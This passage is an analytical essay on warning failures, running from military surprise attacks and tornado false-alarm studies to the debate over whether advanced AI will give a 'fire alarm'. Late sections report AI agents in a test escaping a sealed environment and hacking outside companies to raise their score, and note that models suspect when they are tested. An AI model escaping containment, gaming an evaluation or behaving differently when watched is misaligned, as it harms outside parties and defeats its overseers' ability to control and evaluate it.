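Dahl (2013), in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, compared failures with successes more widely, including terrorist attacks. He found that success depended more on precise intelligence about a particular attack, and leaders willing to act on it, than on better analysis or more imagination. Wohlstetter attributed the surprise at Pearl Harbor to a failure to pick the signals out of the noise, but Dahl thought the main problem was a lack of specific intelligence to act on.

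Specific reports partly answer Handel's worry that collecting more intelligence brings more noise. A report that gives a date and a target makes it easier to tell an attack from an exercise than another hundred reports of troop movements would. The warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine were of this kind, and Gat suspects that the American prediction of the date came from a senior source inside Russia. But France and Germany still did not believe that Russia would invade.

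Dahl's condition about willing leaders is harder to test. Burkett (2017), a CIA historian who reviewed the book, objects that when policymakers reject a warning, Dahl blames the intelligence agencies for not making it clear or specific enough. If so, almost any outcome will fit the theory, because a warning's quality is judged by whether leaders accepted it. Researchers could test the condition better by judging how precise the warning was, and how open the leaders were to it, before looking at what happened next.

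Burkett praises the book's appendix, which lists 227 unsuccessful plots and attacks against American targets between 1987 and 2012. Terrorism is easier to study this way than war because foiling a plot often means arresting someone, which leaves a record. The list alone cannot give a success rate for intelligence, because there is no matching list of attacks that succeeded and because some plots fail when the plotters are incompetent.

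### Where a warning goes wrong

Ikani breaks warning into analysis, communication and leaders' response, and grades each on a five-point scale from complete failure to full success. She applies the scale to three cases.

| Case | Analysis | Communication | Leaders' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 in the UK | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate |
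| EU before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 | Moderate | Near success | Significant failure |

The American case shows why it helps to separate the stages, since better spying would have made little difference. US intelligence knew in 2015 that Russian hackers had entered the Democratic National Committee's network, and correctly identified them. An FBI agent phoned the committee, but the switchboard put him through to a general help desk. When he reached an employee, that person doubted he was from the FBI. The committee did not cooperate fully for another nine months.

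A warning can also succeed without preventing an attack. Ikani calls the American warning about Ukraine a success because the US government received it in time, understood it and believed it, although the invasion went ahead. That is a sensible way to judge an intelligence service. But Ikani's comparison does not settle whether surprise is avoidable, because all three cases in the table ended badly and were chosen to illustrate the scale.

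She attributes the EU's disbelief in the Crimea case partly to the cry-wolf effect. The Polish and Swedish foreign ministers had warned for months that Russia would go further in Ukraine, and colleagues dismissed them as "Russia hawks". This is doubtful evidence for the effect, because officials who thought Poland was prejudiced against Russia, or who wanted to keep buying Russian gas, could have ignored the warnings even if no earlier warning had been false.

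### Measuring the cry-wolf effect

In a series of laboratory experiments collected in *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied how false alarms damage the credibility of later warnings. He began with simple threats, then varied the pacing of warnings, the probability of the threat and people's opportunity to protect themselves. He also tried to restore people's trust by explaining why an alarm had been false.

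*Termination of a stressful task reduces fear of an approaching shock*, by Alexander Hess and Breznitz, shows how such laboratories measured fear. In the experiment, 96 people waited six minutes for an electric shock they could not avoid. Half of them also did a stressful task that ended 30 seconds before the shock was due, and their heart rates then indicated less fear. The experiment did not test false alarms, but it shows a limit of the method. A slower heartbeat is evidence that someone is less afraid, but a calm person may still take shelter.

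Simmons and Sutter (2009) studied false alarms outside the laboratory in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*. They compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 across parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that turned out false), controlling for other influences. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado could be expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more. The study did not observe anyone ignoring a warning, and areas with more false alarms may differ in ways that the controls missed. But the effect was similar when Simmons and Sutter measured the ratio over different areas and periods.

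They also found that false alarms and warning time affected casualties by about the same amount. This suggests that forecasters could not save lives by detecting more tornadoes if that meant more false alarms, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms, because the two effects would roughly cancel out. American forecasters have since raised their threshold for issuing a warning. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, they now miss more tornadoes as a result.

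Surveys are less consistent. In *Cry Wolf Effect* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that the actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they would take protective action. An earlier survey of people living with tornado warnings did find a link with behaviour, although its respondents did not accurately know their local ratio. Respondents may also misreport what they do when a siren sounds. The casualty figures avoid that problem, but they can't show why people died.

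LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, controlled the false alarms directly. In their experiment, 388 students managed a town's roads through 60 simulated winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 of play money, and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Most students received advice from a computer, which recommended salting when the chance of freezing reached a threshold of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%.

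With the 20% threshold, 29 of the computer's 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms, or 64%. With the 10% threshold, 38 of 56 were, or 68%. Students who received advice based on the 20% threshold made the recommended choice about 16% more often than people who received no advice. With the 10% threshold, the difference was only about 5%. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* quotes the researchers' claim that this was the first significant cry-wolf effect they knew of in a controlled weather experiment, though its size was moderate.

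Reducing false alarms helped only up to a point. Students followed the advice about as much at the 30% threshold as at 20%. At 40%, where the computer missed more freezing nights, the advice made no difference to their choices. Telling them the probability of freezing along with the recommendation worked better than reducing false alarms, which supports grading alarms by strength.

### Storms do not wait for people to get tired

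None of these studies found that responses fell nearly as far as in the invented example of the two warning systems, where commanders ignored half of all alarms. But the students saw a real freeze on 18 of their 60 nights, and about a quarter of American tornado warnings are correct, while a warning system for war may go decades without a correct alarm. People therefore have far less reason to keep responding to it.

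An enemy can also choose when to attack. Suppose a country responds to 90% of alarms in ordinary months but only 60% in the month after a false alarm, and that one month in five follows a false alarm. Storms arrive at random, so the average response rate to them would be 84%, but an enemy who waits for the month after a false alarm faces a rate of only 60%. He can even cause the false alarm himself, by massing troops and then sending them home. The weather studies could therefore be right about how much false alarms weaken people's responses and still understate the danger in war.

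On the other hand, commanders should lose less confidence in warnings when an expected attack does not come than residents do after a false tornado warning. A mobilisation might have deterred the attack, whereas a warning cannot stop a tornado. Commanders may not reason that way, though. Soldiers also have less freedom than householders to ignore an alarm, because a commander can order them to respond. The commander's trust in the warnings therefore matters much more than theirs, and no weather experiment has measured it.

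### Handel's advice against his own paradoxes

In 1977 Handel advised planning to fight without warning, mobilising when in doubt and keeping competing groups of analysts. Mobilising when in doubt produces false alarms, which Handel himself argued make people less ready to respond to the next warning.

The spring alert of 1973 shows the harm the advice can do. Handel told Betts that Elazar complained afterwards of being unable to argue effectively against the intelligence officers. But the alert also led the army to move a reserve armoured brigade to a camp nearer the Golan front, and Gat credits that move, along with the extra tanks sent in October, with saving the Golan Heights. So a false alarm does less harm if it leads to lasting improvements in the defence, not just a temporary call-up.

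Less demanding precautions reduce the conflict further. Barnea argues that officers deciding whether to raise an alert should weigh how bad an attack would be as well as how likely it is. By that standard, the Israeli army should have put its forces on the Gaza border on alert before dawn on 7 October 2023, even though it thought an attack unlikely. A dawn alert demands far less than calling up the reserves, so a much smaller chance of attack is enough to justify it. If units do it every morning, it doesn't depend on a prediction that a quiet day could prove wrong, so no general has to risk his reputation on it. Soldiers may still become careless about the routine.

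Planning to fight even if no warning comes also avoids the paradoxes about alarms, since it does not depend on anyone raising or believing one, but it is expensive. Handel included cheaper measures, such as contingency plans and exercises that begin with a surprise attack. Gat recommends keeping enough forces in place to prevent a total collapse, though not enough to win at once. Such planning is probably the most robust part of the advice, because it still helps when the analysts are wrong. Handel claimed only that his lessons could dampen the effects of surprise, not that they were certain to prevent it.

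There is little evidence on competing analysts. Barnea writes that the Agranat Commission's main recommendation was to give the prime minister an intelligence adviser independent of the army. Yehoshafat Harkabi, a former head of military intelligence, took the post but resigned after a year, citing a lack of resources and cooperation, and nobody has held it since. The failure of 2023 is therefore not a fair test of that reform. The United States has many agencies and has reformed them dozens of times since 1947. It missed the war of 1973 and predicted the invasion of Ukraine, but if Gat is right about the source inside Russia, that prediction may owe more to American spying than to competition between analysts.

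## The argument that advanced AI will give no fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) is about a danger that people might ignore even if no enemy hid it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. Some people argued at the time that AGI was too far off to do useful work on its safety. Yudkowsky replied that they were in effect waiting for an event to tell everyone when to start, and that no such event would come.

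### What a fire alarm does

Smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of fire than a ringing alarm, because most alarms are false. Yet people are more willing to leave a building when an alarm rings than when they see smoke. Yudkowsky attributes this to fear of embarrassment. A ringing alarm is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it is ringing, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on, so nobody looks foolish for walking out.

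His evidence is an experiment by Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. Students filled in questionnaires while the researchers sent white smoke into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. When students sat in groups of three, someone reported it in only three of the eight groups. Ten other students each sat with actors, who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went back to work. Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room* recounts that only one of the ten reported it, and the other nine stayed for the full six minutes, coughing and rubbing their eyes.

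If each member of a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, someone would have reported it 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). With only eight groups, the true rate for groups could be anywhere from about 9% to 76%, but even 76% is well below 98%.

It is less clear that embarrassment was the reason. Students who stayed told the researchers they had decided the smoke wasn't from a fire. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Grace (2021) notes that Latané and Darley favoured a different explanation, that calm companions make people less likely to see the smoke as dangerous. Someone who thinks the smoke is steam needs better evidence to leave, whereas an embarrassed person needs permission. The experiment can't easily separate the two explanations, because a person who wants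 to avoid embarrassment has a motive to believe the smoke is steam.

The effect may not extend to clearer emergencies. Skeptoid describes a later study of videos of public conflicts. At least one bystander intervened about 90% of the time, and intervention was more likely when more people were present. A fight is harder to explain away than smoke. A larger crowd also includes more people who might act. If each of ten people independently has a 20% chance of stepping in, the chance that at least one does is 89%. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on the signs of AGI being ambiguous.

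### Why he expected every sign to be arguable

Yudkowsky used earlier inventions as evidence. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Fermi could see how to do it in the last few months before it happened, but physicists outside the project probably still thought it was decades away while his reactor was running in a Chicago squash court.

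Two examples chosen because the inventions came sooner than experts predicted can't show how often experts are this wrong. Yudkowsky accepts that people also said "fifty years" when the invention was decades away. He argues that the accurate and inaccurate forecasts felt the same to the people making them, because "fifty years" mostly meant "I don't see how to do this." A confident forecast that AGI is decades away is therefore weak evidence that it is, but that doesn't show that AGI is near.

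Forecasts by AI researchers gave Yudkowsky another reason for doubt. Grace and colleagues had surveyed 352 of them. They asked some when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and this group collectively gave a 50% chance of it happening within 44 years. They asked others a nearly identical question, when machines could take over every occupation, and this group gave a 50% chance within 121 years. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that the second group gave later dates because they had first dated a series of easier jobs. Whatever the reason, answers that differ by 77 years are a poor guide to when safety work should start.

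Progress in AI is also hard to interpret because the first impressive tasks that machines master tend to need less intelligence than people thought. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, researchers learned much more about how far narrow methods could go in chess than about progress towards AGI. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, more seriously because its methods were more general, but anyone could argue that Go was easy too. He concluded that "the smoke under the door is always going to be arguable", and that nothing short of a working AGI would produce common knowledge of the danger.

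He offered a test for readers who give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by a certain date but feel too unsure to act. They imagine that everyone else gives the same estimate and agrees on what to do about it. If acting then feels much easier, their hesitation was about other people rather than the date.

Yudkowsky also expected institutions that handle a distant danger badly to do no better when it comes closer. This is too sweeping, since Japan surprised the US Navy at Pearl Harbor but found it waiting at Midway six months later. However, the navy had survived its first mistake, and Yudkowsky doubts that people would survive one with AGI.

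### Grace's reply

Grace agrees that people often hold back from caution when others are watching, but she doubts that fire alarms solve this problem. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. She also cites a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester that killed ten people, all in the restaurant. According to an evacuation expert, customers who could see the smoke and hear the alarms thought they had time to finish their meals.

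Grace thinks that when fire alarms do work, they often work for simpler reasons. They wake people up, the noise is unbearable, and in a school or dormitory someone in authority will insist that everyone leaves. An alarm also gives a cautious person something to point to, so that others don't have to take that person's word that they smell smoke.

In her view, concern about most dangers grows gradually. When there is a fire, for example, one person asks whether anyone can smell smoke, another agrees, and someone goes to look. A few scientists who worried about recombinant DNA experiments persuaded others over time despite opposition, and the field held a conference on the risks at Asilomar. Concern about the ozone layer also spread from a small group, and a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences led to national bans on the chemicals responsible.

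Commenting on Grace's essay *Beyond fire alarms* on the LessWrong forum, one reader objected that gradual concern had failed to prevent the Covid-19 pandemic, the Challenger disaster and the Chernobyl meltdown. Grace and the commenter both chose their examples by outcome, so neither list shows how often gradual concern works. Whether it works in time also depends on how fast the danger grows.

Grace's most useful point is that people build fire alarms. An organisation can choose a measurable threshold in advance, when caution is not embarrassing, and decide what to do if AI crosses it. She also suggests that companies appoint the equivalent of fire wardens, with the authority to stop a project. But people would have to agree on the threshold before they knew how dangerous crossing it would be, and a low threshold would bring back Handel's problem of false alarms.

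### Accidents as warning shots

*What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* distinguishes a fire alarm from a "warning shot". A fire alarm is an achievement that people widely agree to treat as a sign of AGI, as a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad might have been. A warning shot is dangerous behaviour, such as an AI trying to break out of a lab. AI has passed many of the proposed milestones, including chess, Go and creating art, without convincing most people that AGI was near. A warning shot could be more persuasive because people don't need to agree in advance on what it would mean.

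In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed such an accident. Agents it was testing had broken out of a sealed environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced the company to pause its training. He later said that AI development might have to slow down so that society could adapt. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called alarming AI behaviour "a warning shot to us all".

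Altman's reaction supports Grace's view, because he had been a leading advocate of faster AI development. But repeated accidents could make people less worried if none of them does much damage, just as Egypt's harmless exercises reassured Israeli soldiers before the 1973 war.

### Embarrassment and noise

Neither Yudkowsky nor Grace cites Handel or other work on surprise attacks, so the similarity between the arguments doesn't come from borrowing. Handel and Yudkowsky both hold that people can have plenty of evidence and still not act. Yudkowsky blames what people are willing to admit in front of others, while Handel puts more weight on noise, false alarms and an enemy who hides its plans.

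Common knowledge would not have spared Israel the surprise of 1973. Israeli and American officials could all see the Egyptian army by the canal, but they shared a mistaken explanation for it. Zeira didn't predict war because he thought it was unlikely, not because he feared embarrassment. Yudkowsky's account better fits Dayan and Elazar, who were reluctant to challenge Zeira after the false alarm that spring.

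The two arguments also differ about false alarms. Yudkowsky can't recall ever leaving a building for an alarm and finding a real fire. By Handel's reasoning, he should have learned to ignore alarms, but he thinks people leave anyway because it is socially acceptable. Grace's examples of ignored alarms are closer to what Handel would predict. The burden of responding probably explains much of the difference, because standing outside for ten minutes is trivial compared with mobilising an army or halting work on a new AI model.

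Analysts can at least look at how often military build-ups have ended in war, but there is no such base rate for AGI. Yudkowsky says we would need to watch a thousand Earths develop AI to learn whether a victory at Go reliably comes ten years before AGI.

A new technology also isn't trying to catch people off guard, unlike Egypt, which timed its attack to do so. AI may become a partial exception. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that some models now suspect when they are being tested. This makes a test that finds nothing alarming harder to interpret, as a quiet border is.

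Handel and Yudkowsky nevertheless give similar advice. Handel told armies to plan on having no warning, and Yudkowsky told researchers to start safety work without waiting for a sign. Both recommendations are sound whether embarrassment or noise keeps people from acting.

### The case that an alarm has sounded

A week after OpenAI disclosed the accident, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories, and Willison (2026) put the total number of signatories at 1,324. In the text, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they warned that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and asked the US government to support an international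 effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that development.

Each student in the smoke-filled room saw only calm faces, but after July 2026 AI researchers could see the names of more than a thousand worried colleagues. Admitting to worry was therefore probably much less embarrassing than in 2017. An October 2025 statement against superintelligence was explicitly meant to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures opposed a rush to build it.

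In November 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, called for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He also wanted limits on how fast AI could be used to improve AI, and slower frontier development overall. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company delayed its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety work. Amodei and Altman are now among those raising fears of catastrophe, whereas Yudkowsky had predicted that heads of major AI research groups would still be dismissing such fears even when AGI was almost complete.

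METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, tested models mainly on software tasks and measured the length of task they could complete half the time, with length defined as how long a skilled human would take (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). This length was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Three more years at that rate would bring ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase. The gradual growth of concern that Grace describes might therefore be too slow, even if it is working.

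*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis. The task lengths were less certain. One possible error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at METR's rate of growth, that would change the date when AI reaches a given level by only about four months.

### The case that it has not

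People still disagree about what the measurements mean. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models did worse on work requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

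METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was even harder to interpret. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations". Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the assessment as strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but saw only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. This is close to what Yudkowsky meant by arguable smoke, and the redactions make it harder for outsiders to settle the argument.

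The US government has not treated the danger as established either. On 14 September 2026 President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). Two weeks later he and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). In November Trump said he didn't mind guardrails, according to Reuters, but later that month Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

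If everyone knew that everyone accepted the danger, a president could hardly call it a hoax without embarrassment. Officials can also dismiss a warning because of who gives it. Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). EU officials had discounted Polish and Swedish warnings about Russia as the views of hawks.

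Even people who accept the danger disagree about what to do. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", and the July letter asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

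An alarm has therefore sounded for many people inside the AI industry, but not for the US government. Grace's account of gradually rising concern fits these events better than Yudkowsky's prediction that people would stay about as uncertain as before until very near the end. But Yudkowsky was right that people would keep disputing the signs.

Even if the danger were common knowledge, companies and countries would each have a reason not to slow down until the others did. Unlike a student who walks out of a smoky room, a company that slows down alone is still exposed to the danger from what its rivals build, and it may lose business to them. The signatories of the July letter wrote that companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally.
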